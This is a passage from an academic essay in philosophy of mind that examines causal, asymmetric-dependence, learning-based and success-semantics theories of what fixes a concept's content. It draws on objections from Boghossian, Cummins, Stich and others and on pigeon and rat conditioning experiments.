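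Conversations still cause us to apply the concept under normal conditions, because there is nothing abnormal about being reminded of something. The tuba and the star also remain a problem, since the right viewing conditions depend on what the concept is about. And good light doesn't prevent mistakes caused by false beliefs, such as the belief that cows have manes. Boghossian imagines someone who sees a currawong, a black and white Australian bird, and thinks it is a magpie. They may believe that there are no currawongs in Australia, or that the Pope is always right and has declared this bird a magpie. Given suitable other beliefs, almost any belief could lead someone to take a bird that isn't a magpie for one. The theorist has to exclude all these endless combinations without mentioning what any of the beliefs are about.

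Boghossian adds that even if somebody found the right description by luck, we could never confirm that it was right. To check that it excluded a belief, we would need to know in non-semantic terms what having that belief involves, which is what a theory of content should tell us. This argument seems weaker, since we normally accept theories because they work in the cases we can check.

Fodor also objected that even if only cows cause COW in good light, its content might be *cow in good light*. He added that even if COW means *cow* when the light is good, we still need a reason to think that it means the same in the dark. It might mean *cow* by day and *cow or horse* by night, in which case the farmer was right about the animal behind the hedge.

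### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own theory, which he introduced in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and developed in "A Theory of Content" (1990), starts from the fact that all sorts of things cause COW. It then asks which of these causal connections the others depend on. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's formulation, a concept is about Xs if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a law that Xs cause the concept.
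2. If Ys, which are not Xs, also cause the concept as Ys, their doing so depends on Xs causing it, and Xs causing it does not depend on Ys doing so.
3. This dependence is synchronic, which means that it holds at a single time.

The laws in the first condition are more like the laws of geology than those of fundamental physics. They hold only when other things are equal, so a cow that nobody notices is not a counterexample. They connect properties rather than individual animals, so there can be a law about unicorns even though there are no unicorns.

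The second condition gives the theory its name. It includes the words "as Ys" because one thing has many properties. If someone gives the farmer a cow as a birthday present, the present brings COW to mind because it is a cow, not because it is a present, so we needn't ask what a law linking birthday presents to COW depends on.

The third condition excludes dependence that is only historical. After training, a bell makes a dog salivate because food already did, but salivating isn't a thought about food. Cummins gives a harder case. A girl called Broomhilda practises on shrews to learn to catch mice, which her tribe needs for a potion. Nobody would have shown her shrews if the tribe hadn't wanted mice, and she couldn't respond to mice if she hadn't practised on shrews. Her responses to mice and to shrews therefore depend on each other, though her concept is about mice. Fodor replies that only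 her present dispositions matter. Cummins finds this ad hoc, but it has some independent appeal, since two people can learn the same concept in different ways.

When the farmer sees a horse on a dark night, it brings COW to mind because it looks like a cow. If we removed the law that cows cause COW, looking like a cow would no longer have this effect, so such horses would no longer cause COW. If we instead removed the law that such horses cause COW, perhaps by giving the farmer a good torch, cows would still cause COW. The horse law therefore depends on the cow law and not the reverse, so COW is about cows, and the farmer was wrong to apply it to the horse.

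The lookalike content *cow or horse on a dark night* fails for the same reason, because horses on dark nights cause COW only because cows do, and cows could still cause it if the horses didn't. The theory also accounts for thoughts about absent things, since talk of milk makes the farmer think of cows only because cows themselves can. It also allows for concepts that really are disjunctive, such as SIBLING, which both brothers and sisters cause without either connection depending on the other.

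### Three ways to interfere

Fodor's account depends on what we imagine when we remove a law. Hilary Putnam remarks in *A Theory of Reference* that the natural response to "What would happen if cats didn't cause people to say 'cat'?" would be to ask what situation the questioner had in mind. Fodor can't answer "one in which the word means something else", because his theory is meant to explain meaning.

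Cummins divides the causal route into two links. The animal produces a certain look, and the look brings the concept to mind. Applied to the farmer, this gives three ways to interfere:

| What we change | Do cows still cause COW? | Do horses on dark nights still cause COW? |
|---|---|---|
| Horses stop looking like cows in the dark | Yes | No |
| A disease changes how cows look | No | Yes |
| The cow-like look stops bringing COW to mind | No | No |

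To get Fodor's result, we have to remove the law that horses cause COW by changing how horses look, but remove the law that cows cause COW by changing what the cow look causes. If we removed the second law the same way as the first, by giving cows a disfiguring disease, horses would still cause COW. Cummins admits he has no conclusive argument against treating the two laws differently, but doubts that something so contrived can explain why COW is about cows.

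Fodor also stated the theory in terms of possible worlds, which removes the need for two rules. Possible worlds are complete ways that things could have been, and they are nearer to ours the more they resemble it. Boghossian reports that, on this version, a world in which only cows cause COW must be nearer to ours than any world in which some other things cause COW and cows don't. Requiring cows to cause COW in every world where anything does would be too strong, since the farmer could have used the same mental item to think about cats.

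This seems to answer Cummins's complaint. We can ignore the case in which neither animal causes COW and ask only whether a world in which COW responds to cows alone is nearer than one in which it responds to horses alone.

Fodor disliked explaining laws in this way. Rønning (2008) quotes him in *Naturalizing Meaning* as saying that relations between properties are deeper than counterfactuals about individuals, and that we can know such a relation holds without much idea of which counterfactuals it makes true. He may be right, but without a way to tell which law depends on which, we can't tell what the theory implies about COW.

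### Which world is nearer?

Fodor argued that the right world would be nearer because it takes fewer changes to reach. His example was water and its Twin Earth lookalike, but the reasoning also applies to cows and horses. To reach either world, we have to make the two animals perfectly distinguishable. To reach the horse-only world, we must also change whatever now disposes the farmer to use COW for things of the same kind as the local cows. This extra change may be a change in the farmer's intentions, but Fodor said that we can count it without describing it that way.

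Boghossian replies that some things may be much easier to make recognisable than others. Suppose that a slight change to the tissue in our nostrils would give every horse an unmistakable smell, but that making cows unmistakable would require rebuilding our eyes. The horse-only world might then require less physical change overall. We could still rank it as further away by deciding that a change in what the farmer intends outweighs any change to noses, but then we would be using content to measure the distance.

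The objection shows that counting changes can't guarantee the right ranking, but it doesn't show that the ranking is wrong for any real concept. It also suggests that the theory looks so plausible for COW because we already know what COW is about when we judge which changes are large.

In a different example from Putnam, people who pretend to be soldiers cause others to say "soldier". It is easier to imagine that they didn't because "soldier" had a different meaning than because everyone was infallible at spotting impostors, which seems very remote. But if the word had a different meaning, real soldiers wouldn't cause it either, so the dependence would run both ways. This example is less damaging to the possible-worlds version, which ignores situations where neither group causes the word.

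Putnam also questions the notion of a cause. When a pressure cooker explodes, we say the stuck valve caused it, not the absence of holes elsewhere in the pot, though the explosion required both. Putnam thinks our interests make the difference, and being interested in something already involves thinking about it. If we counted every contributing factor as a cause, the past behaviour of English speakers would be a cause of "cat". Without that behaviour, cats wouldn't cause the word, but the behaviour could still contribute to the word's use if it meant something else. The dependence would be asymmetric, so the theory would wrongly imply that "cat" is about the history of English.

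### Patterns on the retina

A cow brings COW to mind by way of light on the farmer's retina. Suppose for simplicity that cows cause COW only through one retinal pattern. If that pattern stopped causing COW, cows would stop causing it too. But if cows changed their appearance, they would stop causing COW, while the pattern would still cause it whenever it occurred. The pattern therefore meets all three of Fodor's conditions, so on his theory COW should be about a pattern on the retina.

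Fodor answered that there is no such pattern, and no fixed list of patterns either. Someone who knows enough about cows can infer that one is near from a whiff, a distant bell or a broken fence. Almost any stimulus could lead to that inference, so the rival content would have to be an endless list of stimuli, and Fodor denied that a simple concept could have such a content.

Boghossian accepts this reply for the sake of argument and then uses it against Fodor. If background beliefs allow almost any stimulus to cause COW, they also allow almost anything that isn't a cow to cause it, so it is hard to describe a world in which only cows do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises another problem. If one sensory pattern stopped causing COW, cows would still cause it through other patterns, and if cows looked, sounded and smelled different, the old patterns would still cause it. So there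 is no single law on which all the others depend, and the theory gives COW no content.

This theory, like others, has to explain why perception is about the cow rather than the eye. Stipulating that concepts are about things beyond the body wouldn't explain it.

### Electrodes and injuries

If COW is an event in the brain, a well-placed electrode could produce it, and so might a hallucinogenic drug. These causes don't work by resembling cows, and they would presumably still work if cows had no effect on the farmer. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa concluded that concepts would rarely, if ever, meet Fodor's second condition.

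We might say that electrodes don't count because they interfere with the normal working of the brain, and we might say the same of injuries. After a small stroke, the farmer might be unable to recognise cows but still think COW on seeing a horse's outline at dusk. The stroke would be a small physical change, so the world in which it happens could be quite near, but we want to disregard that world because the farmer's brain isn't working properly there.

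Fodor could say that the laws hold only other things being equal, as geological laws do, and that a healthy brain is one of the conditions. But biologists have to judge whether something is malfunctioning, for example when a heart fails to pump, and geologists never do. If Fodor's theory needs the distinction between functioning and malfunctioning, it needs some account of proper function, which the appeal to dependence between laws was supposed to make unnecessary.

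### Does the dependence explain anything?

According to the theory, a horse can set off a certain event in the farmer's brain *only because* cows can. It would be circular to explain this dependence in the obvious way, by saying that the event is a thought about cows and the farmer has mistaken the horse for one, because the dependence is supposed to explain why the thought is about cows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this objection to several critics and suggests that the theory may be misguided unless there is a better explanation of the dependence.

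The look that cows and horses share gives a partial answer without mentioning content. It explains why both animals would stop causing COW if the look stopped bringing that concept to mind. But both cause COW through the look, so it doesn't explain why horses causing COW depends on cows causing it.

Fodor answered a related worry by saying that the mechanism connecting a concept to what it is about doesn't matter. Physicists detect protons with instruments and a great deal of theory, so other contentful thoughts help to connect protons with the concept PROTON. Fodor held that PROTON is about protons because the connection is reliable, and that we can state this without using any semantic words.

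Cummins thinks it is too easy to avoid semantic words. If a cat once caused CAT through some mechanism M, we can say that a cat would cause CAT if M operated again in similar circumstances. This contains no semantic words, but if M works by drawing inferences from stored knowledge, we need to understand representation to understand M. Cummins compares it to explaining caloric, the fluid that people once identified with heat, as the stuff that increases in a pan of water on a lit stove. This tells us how to pick caloric out, but not what it is. The comparison seems fair. Fodor may have technically met the naturalist's restriction, but we wanted to know what makes a thought be about something, not just when it is.

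### Lookalikes that nobody can tell apart

Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which people once could not tell apart. At that time, anything that stopped jadeite from causing a concept would have stopped nephrite too, and vice versa. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, on Fodor's theory, the concept could not be about either mineral. It could not be about jade in general either, because the law about jade would hold or fail together with the laws about jadeite and nephrite.

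The same problem arises with the mechanical cow that passes every examination. Boghossian argues that a purely causal theory must include all such undetectable lookalikes in a concept's extension. He imagines a liquid that behaves differently from water only under gravity as strong as that inside a black hole, where no human could survive long enough to measure anything. Our inability to tell the liquids apart doesn't make them the same, and it is hard to see why it should stop us from having a concept of just one.

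Fodor responded by adding that COW is about cows only if some cows have actually caused it. This excludes the strange liquid if it exists only on Pluto, because it has then never caused anyone to think of water. But no unicorn has ever caused UNICORN, so Fodor could no longer treat it as a simple concept and would have to say that we build it from others, such as HORSE and HORN. Boghossian also asks us to suppose that our lakes contain traces of the liquid. The liquid then meets the new condition, although it seems to be only an impurity in water, as iron pyrites may be in a sample of gold.

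Robert Rupert's Best Test theory (1999) relies more on actual history. It covers only concepts of natural kinds, such as species and chemical substances, and holds that a concept is about the kind whose members cause it in the highest proportion of encounters. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one kind causes a concept in four out of six encounters, another in three out of three and a third in one out of four. The concept is about the second kind, even though the first has caused it more often. COW is about cows because they cause it in a much higher proportion of encounters than horses do, and *cow or horse on a dark night* isn't a candidate because it isn't a natural kind. Retinal patterns may be ruled out for the same reason. Electrodes that nobody has ever implanted don't matter, because only actual encounters count.

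The theory avoids wrong results largely by restricting itself to natural kinds, which leaves TUBA unexplained. It may give wrong results even among natural kinds. The encyclopedia gives the example of a child whom adults often ask which animal goes "oink, oink". The question nearly always makes the child think of a pig. Real pigs do so less reliably, because the child seldom meets them and doesn't always recognise them. If questions count as a natural kind, the theory wrongly implies that the child's concept PIG is about the question.

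## Can reward and punishment fix what a concept is about?

Cows and horses can both make the farmer think COW, but acting on the thought usually succeeds only with cows. If the farmer fetches a stool and bucket, a cow may give milk, but a horse may kick. If such outcomes shaped what the farmer does when thinking COW, they might explain why the concept is about cows and not about everything that causes it.

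Fred Dretske developed a theory along these lines in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). It starts from indication. *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig 1993) defines a state C as indicating a condition F if and only if F has probability 1 given C and some fixed background conditions.

P(F | C and background conditions) = 1

In Dretske's example, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, as long as nothing else in the neighbourhood would make it ring. It doesn't indicate this if animals there often press doorbells.

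Indication leaves no room for error, because if the bell rings when nobody is there, it wasn't indicating a visitor. Dretske therefore said that C *represents* F only if C has the function of indicating F. C can have this function even when it doesn't perform it, just as a failing heart still has the function of pumping blood. A fuel gauge gets its function from the engineer who designed it. Dretske thought that states of the rat's brain, which no engineer designed, could get theirs through learning.

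### Why the rat presses the bar

In Dretske's main example, a rat is in a box with a light and a bar, and pressing the bar produces food only when the light is on. The light causes a brain state, C, in the rat, but at first C has no effect on the rat's paws. Eventually the rat happens to press the bar while the light is on, and food appears. After enough repetitions, C makes the rat press the bar.

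There are two ways to explain why the rat presses. A *triggering* cause is whatever set off the movement this time, which was the light, acting through C. A *structuring* cause is whatever made C lead to pressing rather than to scratching or nothing. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) gives the example of a house where the garage door opens on a warm day. The triggering cause is the warmth, which bends a metal strip in a thermostat and so completes a circuit to the door's motor. The structuring cause is whatever led someone to connect the thermostat to the door, perhaps a wish to let the dog out in warm weather.

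The fact that C indicates the light is part of the structuring cause of the rat's pressing. Pressing produced food only when the light was on, so it was rewarded when C occurred. In Dretske's terms, learning *recruited* C as a cause of pressing because of what C indicated. C thereby acquired the function of indicating the light, and so came to represent that the light is on. If a blow to the head later produces C in the dark, C fails to perform its function and the rat misrepresents the light as being on. Dretske regarded C as a simple belief, which combines with a desire for food to explain the pressing.

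Lockery and Stich looked for recruitment of this kind in a real nervous system. The sea slug *Aplysia* pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. More than twenty sensory neurons respond to this touch. When experimenters repeatedly paired activity in one of these neurons with a shock to the tail, that neuron's connection to the gill muscles grew stronger, while an unpaired neuron's did not. This was classical conditioning, so the shock came whatever the animal did, whereas the rat's food depends on its behaviour. But in both cases learning favours one internal state over others because of what it indicates, and Lockery and Stich conclude that Dretske's sketch fits the biology well.

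Recruitment also suggests an answer to the disjunction problem, which Rupert sets out in *Representation and Mental Representation*. Suppose a state of the farmer's brain occurs when cows are present and sometimes when horses are. The probability of a cow, given this state, is less than one, so the state indicates only *cow or horse*. But suppose the farmer's actions succeeded only when the animal was a cow, and these successes connected the state to fetching a milking stool rather than a saddle. The state still isn't a reliable sign of cows, but it now has the function of indicating them, so the farmer was wrong about the horse behind the hedge.

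This works only if cows and horses led to different results while the farmer was learning. It may also make the concept's content too narrow, because only some cows give milk. If milk was the reward, the successes favour *cow in milk* over *cow*, and the farmer who applies COW to a bull has made a mistake.

### The light, the switch and the food

Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, raises a similar problem about the rat's box. He imagines that the experimenter closes switch A, which turns on the light and also closes switch B. Switch B connects the bar to the food dispenser. C therefore indicates that the light is on, that both switches are closed, that pressing the bar will produce food, and even that the experimenter is in the lab and the city's power grid is working. Stich is happy to exclude the power grid but can't see how to choose among the light, the switches and the food. He complains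 that Dretske relies on our intuitive idea of a function without analysing it.

If anything, the wiring suggests that C is not about the light. If the bulb burned out, pressing the bar would still produce food whenever B was closed. If someone disconnected B, the light would still come on, but pressing the bar would produce nothing. The food depends on B, and the light is a side effect. So if C is about whatever the reward depends on, it is about switch B, which the rat has never seen.

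A defender of Dretske could reply that the rat can see the light but not the switch, and that learning can recruit a state only for indicating something the animal can detect. This gives the expected answer for the rat, but for the farmer it seems to give the content *thing that looks like a cow*, since looks are what the farmer's eyes detect.

The two ideas differ more in Stich's other example. A dog's owner, Clyde, sometimes comes home drunk, fumbles with the lock and beats the dog. The dog has learned to hide when it hears the fumbling. It detects a sound, but the beating depends on Clyde's mood. The state that makes the dog hide could have the function of indicating the sound or Clyde's mood, or that Clyde is drunk, or that he will beat the dog if it stays.

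### Counting the rewards

A rat can earn the same total reward by following either of two different rules. Suppose a trainer gives a rat 1,000 trials with a light and a tone, which are both on in 500 trials and both off in the other 500. Pressing the bar earns one point if the light is on and loses one point if it is off, and not pressing scores nothing. A rat that presses only when the light is on earns 500 points, and so does a rat that presses only when the tone is on. The totals would still be equal after a million such trials.

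Now suppose the light and tone occur separately in 1% of the 1,000 trials, five with only the light and five with only the tone. Of the other 990, half have both and half have neither.

| When the rat presses | Points won | Points lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light on | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Tone on | 495 | 5 | 490 |
| Light or tone on | 500 | 5 | 495 |
| Light and tone both on | 495 | 0 | 495 |

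Pressing for the light now earns ten points more than pressing for the tone, one point for each trial in which only one of them occurred. But this result depends on punishment as well as reward. If wrong presses lost no points, *light* and *light or tone* would both earn 500 points, as would pressing on every trial, so rewards alone would give the rat no reason to rule out *light or tone*.

It would also be a mistake to assume that the rat's state represents whatever the most rewarding rule tracks. A rat that presses for the tone earns 98% of the maximum reward and may never change its habits. It would be odd to say that this rat's brain represents the light because a rule it doesn't follow would have earned ten more points. Dretske's theory avoids this because it bases content on which internal state learning actually recruited, which has to be determined by experiment.

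### What rewarded animals learn

In "Attention in the Pigeon" (1961), George Reynolds rewarded two pigeons with food for pecking at a white triangle on a red background, and gave them nothing for pecking at a white circle on a green background. Then he showed them the shapes and colours separately, without food. One pigeon pecked mainly at the red background and the other mainly at the triangle. Both birds had been rewarded for pecking at the same combination of red and triangle, but they had learned different things. *La atención en humanos según Reynolds* (2015) repeated the experiment with people and also found that one feature controlled their responses more than the other.

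In *Focused and distributed*, Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman (2026) built such a tie into their training. They taught six pigeons to sort displays of five coloured circles into two categories. One circle always had the right colour for the category. Of the other four, three had colours typical of that category and one had a colour typical of the other. A pigeon could get every display right either by looking at the reliable circle or by following the majority of the other four.

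To find out how the birds were choosing, the experimenters sometimes combined the reliable circle from one category with circles mostly typical of the other, or blanked out some of the circles. They gave food after every choice on these test displays so that the tests wouldn't teach the birds which answer was right. The birds varied in whether they focused on particular circles or spread their attention among them.

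What an animal has already learned also affects what it learns next. In the 1960s, the psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise came before a shock, and then gave them the noise and a light together before each shock. When he later presented the light alone, these rats showed little fear of it. Rats that had only experienced the noise and light together feared the light much more. Both groups had received the same pairings of light and shock, so the light was an equally good sign of a shock for both. Kamin called the effect blocking, because learning about the noise had apparently blocked learning about the light.

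The Behaviorist Book Club's *Some determiners of attention* describes a related result from a 1968 experiment. Pigeons that had already learned about a colour or a shape pecked mostly at that familiar part when they later saw it combined with a new one.

These results count against any theory on which the pattern of rewards alone fixes content, since such a theory would have to give Reynolds's two pigeons the same content. They fit Dretske's theory more easily. Learning could have recruited a state that indicated red in one bird and a state that indicated triangles in the other, and the theory doesn't have to predict which state it will recruit in a given bird.

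They also show that a good indicator may not be recruited. An animal can learn something that doesn't yet affect its movements. In *Attentional Processes in Compound Stimulus Processing by Pigeons*, Sutton and Roberts describe experiments in which rats had to choose a white box over a black one to find food, while the boxes changed places at random. Many rats began by always turning the same way, which found the food about half the time. Researchers concluded that these rats were still learning about black and white. Dretske ties content to the control of movement, so his theory seems unable to specify what such a rat has learned until it starts to choose the white box.

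### New photographs and paintings

Pigeons can also learn categories that we would describe with ordinary concepts. In a 1964 experiment, Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland rewarded pigeons for pecking at photographs with people in them, but not at others. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* lists later studies in which pigeons learned to distinguish natural from man-made structures in aerial photographs, and benign from malignant breast tissue.

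A pigeon might do well in training by memorising the pictures, so the usual check is a transfer test, which uses new examples. In *Symmetry recognition by pigeons*, three birds learned to tell 24 symmetrical patterns from 24 asymmetrical ones, which they could easily have done by rote. They then chose the symmetrical pattern in 78% of tests with new patterns, although these choices earned no reward. Memorising the training patterns doesn't explain this result.

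In 1995, Shigeru Watanabe and colleagues trained pigeons to tell paintings by Monet from paintings by Picasso, then tested them on paintings they had never seen. The pigeons could tell the new Monets and Picassos apart, and Vokey and Tangen report in *Learning an Artist's Style* that they also carried the distinction over to other impressionists and cubists. Yamaguchi, Kitamura and Ito (2003) describe a similar training procedure in *The effect of visual displays for stimulus presentation on pigeons' discrimination*. Their pigeons saw 40 paintings for 30 seconds each. While a painting from one set was showing, pecking could produce food at irregular intervals that averaged 15 seconds. Pecking never produced food while a painting from the other set was showing.

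The pigeons' responses to new paintings don't establish that they had learned the difference between impressionism and cubism. Suppose that a pigeon trained to peck at Picassos now pecks at a painting by Georges Braque, another cubist. The pigeon is right if the state that makes it peck is about cubist paintings, but mistaken if that state is about paintings by Picasso. A transfer test shows how an animal responds to a new case, but not whether the response is correct, which is what content is supposed to settle.

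A test can show which of two features a pigeon is responding to only if some of the pictures have one feature without the other. The new cubist paintings probably shared many simpler features with the old ones, such as sharp edges, and the pigeon could be responding to those. Honeybees can also learn to tell Monets from Picassos (*Honeybees can discriminate between Monet and Picasso paintings*, 2013), but few of us would take this as evidence that bees have a concept of cubism.

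More tests can rule out more candidates. Watanabe's team found that turning the Monets upside down disrupted the pigeons' choices but turning the Picassos upside down didn't, so the objects in the Monets may have influenced those choices. Castro and colleagues describe another study, in which pigeons learning to pick out photographs of people increasingly aimed their pecks at the human figures. These pigeons probably didn't rely on the background, but they could have been responding either to people or to shapes of a certain kind.

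The problem remains when we look inside the brain. Anderson, Parra and colleagues (2020) recorded neurons while pigeons sorted Monets from Picassos (*Pigeon nidopallium caudolaterale, entopallium, and mesopallium ventrolaterale neural responses during categorisation*). In one area, roughly comparable to our prefrontal cortex, activity reflected the categories that the rewards had created. Dretske's theory requires states of this sort, but as long as one painter's works bring food and the other's don't, such activity could represent either *Picasso* or *picture worth pecking*.

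### Monarchs and viceroys

Dretske discussed birds that learn to avoid monarch butterflies. Monarchs store a foul-tasting substance from the milkweed they eat as caterpillars. In his example, the viceroy butterfly looks like a monarch but is harmless, and a bird that has eaten a nasty monarch avoids both. Lockery and Stich add that some monarchs contain none of the substance. The state that makes the bird turn away could therefore be about all monarchs, monarchs and viceroys, or only noxious monarchs.

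Lockery and Stich argue that Dretske has to choose noxious monarchs, because only they produced the bad taste that led to the recruitment. They think this is the wrong answer. Suppose a rat gets food for only some of the presses it makes while a light is on. By the same reasoning, its brain state would represent only the flashes of light that come with food. But the rat can't tell these flashes from the others and keeps pressing for both, so surely it has learned about the light in general. If we say instead that a state is about everything that triggers it, the bird's state is about both monarchs and viceroys, and it can never be wrong.

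Dretske could reply that the bird's state never indicated noxious monarchs in his strict sense, since harmless monarchs triggered it too. This would rule out *noxious monarch* as the state's content. But where there are viceroys, which also trigger the state, the same reasoning rules out *monarch*. The content would then be *monarch or viceroy*, and error would be impossible.

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, turns this into a general dilemma, drawing on Peter Godfrey-Smith's criticism that Dretske was unclear about how strongly a state must correlate with a condition to indicate it. If the correlation must be perfect, a state has fairly definite content, but an animal can misrepresent only after it leaves the conditions in which it learned, and real learners also make mistakes during training. If a weaker correlation is enough, we can allow for those mistakes, but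 we can no longer determine which of the many conditions that correlate with the state to some degree is its content.

Rupert's version of the theory doesn't fit neatly into either half of the dilemma. He keeps the strict definition, accepts that the bird's state indicates *monarch or viceroy*, and lets the actual rewards and punishments select part of what the state indicates. This allows for mistakes during training. But the punishments came from noxious monarchs, so Lockery and Stich's objection still applies.

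Stich has another objection to indication itself. He imagines a region with only monarchs at one end and both species at the other, with viceroys gradually becoming more common in between. A bird's state indicates monarchs at the first end and *monarch or viceroy* at the other. Stich sees no principled way to say where the change happens, or whether a bird in the middle that avoids a rare viceroy has made a mistake.

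Richardson (1996), in *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics*, reports that Dretske replied by insisting on perfect reliability, so that only birds at the very end of the region have a state that indicates monarchs. Richardson objects that a strong wind could blow a viceroy there. Dretske could say that such remote possibilities don't count, but he admitted having no principled way to decide which possibilities are remote enough to ignore. He added that the same problem affects many areas of philosophy. This seems a reasonable answer to the complaint about vagueness, since a distinction can be useful without a sharp boundary. But it doesn't answer the objection that where viceroys are common, birds still seem able to mistake one for a monarch.

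Richardson's own solution uses the bird's learning mechanism as the standard. Suppose a bird will tolerate eating one monarch for every nine viceroys, and it flies towards an area with more and more viceroys. When it reaches a place where the butterflies occur in that ratio, it starts to eat them, and at that moment its monarch representation becomes a viceroy representation. This boundary is precise, but it marks a change in the bird's behaviour. The bird still can't tell the two species apart, and the account doesn't explain why its state was about monarchs before the change, even though viceroys triggered it too.

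Valerie Hardcastle, who supervised the thesis, pointed out that real birds wouldn't behave like this, because one bad experience is usually enough to put them off a food for good. She has also argued that the idea of function implicit in Dretske's theory doesn't match the data on operant conditioning. She suggested repairing it by looking at how learning changes the brain, and concluded that we can explain behaviour by citing which outside conditions correlate with activity in a neural circuit and what movement results. When several conditions correlate with the same activity, she lets the animal's goals help pick one out. Dretske could accept much of this, though an appeal to goals needs an account of what the goals are about.

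### From one movement to many

The rat's state has one function, to make the rat press a bar. Ludwig doubts that we can extend the theory from this case to human beliefs. Someone who believes that you have insulted them might return the insult, plot your downfall or do nothing, depending on what else they believe and want. Similarly, COW may lead the farmer to fetch a stool, close a gate or telephone a neighbour, and learning does not seem to have recruited it to cause any single movement.

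Dretske could say that learning recruits a belief to help produce many kinds of behaviour in combination with other states. Ludwig replies that simple reinforcement can't explain this, because it strengthens a link between one state and one movement, and it is unclear what else could. Much remains to be explained, but the objection doesn't prove that no explanation is possible. A more flexible kind of learning might let one state guide many actions.

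Ludwig also argues that content comes too late to explain behaviour. C acquires its function only once it has come to cause the pressing, so the function can't explain why it came to do so. The explanation is that C already *indicated* the light. If Ludwig is right, Dretske failed in his main aim of showing that content itself explains what we do, though he might still have been right about what gives C its content.

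### What would have earned a reward

The child who has seen only brown cows has received smiles that fit both *cow* and *brown cow*. But the child's parents would also have smiled if the child had applied COW to a black cow, so perhaps a concept's content depends on which applications *would have* earned a reward. On this view, reward and punishment can fix the content even if the light and the tone always occur together in training, as long as pressing would have earned a point with the light alone and lost one with the tone alone.

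Whatever produces the reward determines which applications of a concept would earn it. In Stich's box, a switch produces the reward, so the counterfactuals favour *switch B is closed* over *the light is on*. If a person gives the reward, it depends on that person's judgement, which can be wrong.

Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, describes a man called Henry driving through a district full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like barns from the road. Goldman asked whether Henry could know that he was looking at a barn. Suppose Henry is also teaching a child about barns, smiling when the child seems right and frowning when the child seems wrong. He would smile if the child called one of the fronts a barn.

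We can score this like the trials with the light and the tone. Henry and the child pass 1,000 objects. Henry takes 500 of them to be barns, but ten of those are only fronts. If the child applies BARN only to the 490 real barns, it earns 490 smiles. If it applies BARN to everything that Henry takes to be a barn, it earns 500. The lookalike therefore earns more reward than the target. On the counterfactual version, this is true even in a district with no fronts, because Henry *would* smile at one if it were there.

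Even if we count only the smiles Henry would give after getting out of the car and looking behind the fronts, a better fake might still fool him. Lockery and Stich observe that someone can believe the stone in a ring is a diamond without having any idea how to tell diamonds from fakes. The people who taught them the word may have been no better at it. If we count only the rewards of a trainer who never mistakes anything else for a diamond, we choose the trainer by assuming that the concept is about diamonds, which is what the rewards were supposed to fix.

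The theory also can't rely on Henry's own concept of a barn, just as it couldn't rely on a parent's concept of a cow. If the theory treats Henry only as something that smiles in response to certain patterns of light, the child's concept seems to be about whatever triggers the smile, including the fronts.

Another problem is that two trainers could agree about every actual case but disagree about cases that never arise. Suppose both parents on the remote farm smile whenever their child applies COW to one of the brown cows. One of them would also smile if the child applied it to a black cow. The other has always assumed that cows are brown and would frown, but has never had a reason to mention it. If the parents take turns teaching, whether the child would have been rewarded for applying COW to a black cow depends on which parent was teaching.

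Now suppose that each parent teaches a different child. The two children have the same lessons and respond in the same ways, and both would apply COW to a black cow. On the counterfactual theory, one of them would be right and the other wrong. Content may well depend on facts outside the thinker, as many philosophers have concluded from Putnam's Twin Earth. But the liquid on Twin Earth at least causes people's thoughts about it. The parents' assumptions about black cows have had no effect on either child, and it is hard to see why they should determine what either child is thinking about. Dretske's theory treats the two children alike because it relies on what actually happened. For the same reason, it is hard to tell from the theory whether their concepts are about cows or brown cows.

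Perhaps we should look for rewards that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as the foul taste of a noxious monarch butterfly to a bird. Buckner bases content on the learner's own ability to discover mistakes. A learner can adjust its representations when its predictions fail, and Buckner holds that a representation is about whatever these adjustments reliably tend to make it track better over time. Someone who bites into a wax apple is surprised and becomes a little better at recognising apples, so APPLE can be about apples even though wax ones sometimes cause it. This theory doesn't need a trainer, but it can't help with a fake that would never surprise the learner. A bird that tried to predict what tastes bad might also end up tracking the foul-tasting substance rather than monarchs.

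Stich's list of rivals to *the light is on* includes *pressing the bar will earn a reward*. A rat that pressed the bar in exactly the situations where this was true would never miss a reward or get a punishment in any actual or possible trial, however the rewards arose. If the content of a state is the condition whose detection would earn the most reward, no other candidate can do better than this one.

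To exclude it, we could require the content to explain why the response brings a reward. The fact that the farmer is milking a cow helps explain why there is milk in the bucket, whereas saying that milking will produce milk does not. But the rat gets food because of the switch, not the light, and a full explanation of the milk would mention that the cow has recently had a calf.

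## Is content fixed by what an agent wants and by when its actions succeed?

Milk rewards the farmer partly because the farmer wants it. Someone who went out hoping for a ride would be pleased to find a horse and disappointed to find a cow. Success semantics uses desires to explain the content of beliefs. It holds that a belief is true in exactly those conditions in which the actions it leads to would satisfy the desires that motivate them.

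The idea comes from Frank Ramsey, who in 1927 discussed a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so Ramsey suggested that the chicken believes they are poisonous. He meant this account only for simple beliefs, but J. T. Whyte extended it to all beliefs in 1990. In Whyte's version, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that, if the belief and any desire together cause an action, the action will fulfil that desire. *Success semantics* (Nanay, 2012) discusses this version.

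### Food in the fridge

Suppose the farmer is hungry and has a belief, B, that leads to opening the fridge rather than the oven. Opening the fridge gets the farmer food if there is food in it, so B is the belief that there is food in the fridge. Cheese in the fridge would also guarantee success, but so would ham. The truth condition therefore has to be the weakest condition that guarantees success, which is why Ramsey wrote "if and only if".

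The theory also explains why the farmer was wrong about the horse behind the hedge. Going out with a cow halter could succeed only if a cow was there, no matter how often horses cause the farmer to think COW. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, thinks such theories have an advantage because they needn't separate good causes of a belief from bad ones. Like Shea, Papineau thinks we need content to explain success, since events in the brain might explain why the farmer's hand moved to the fridge door but not why the farmer ended up with food.

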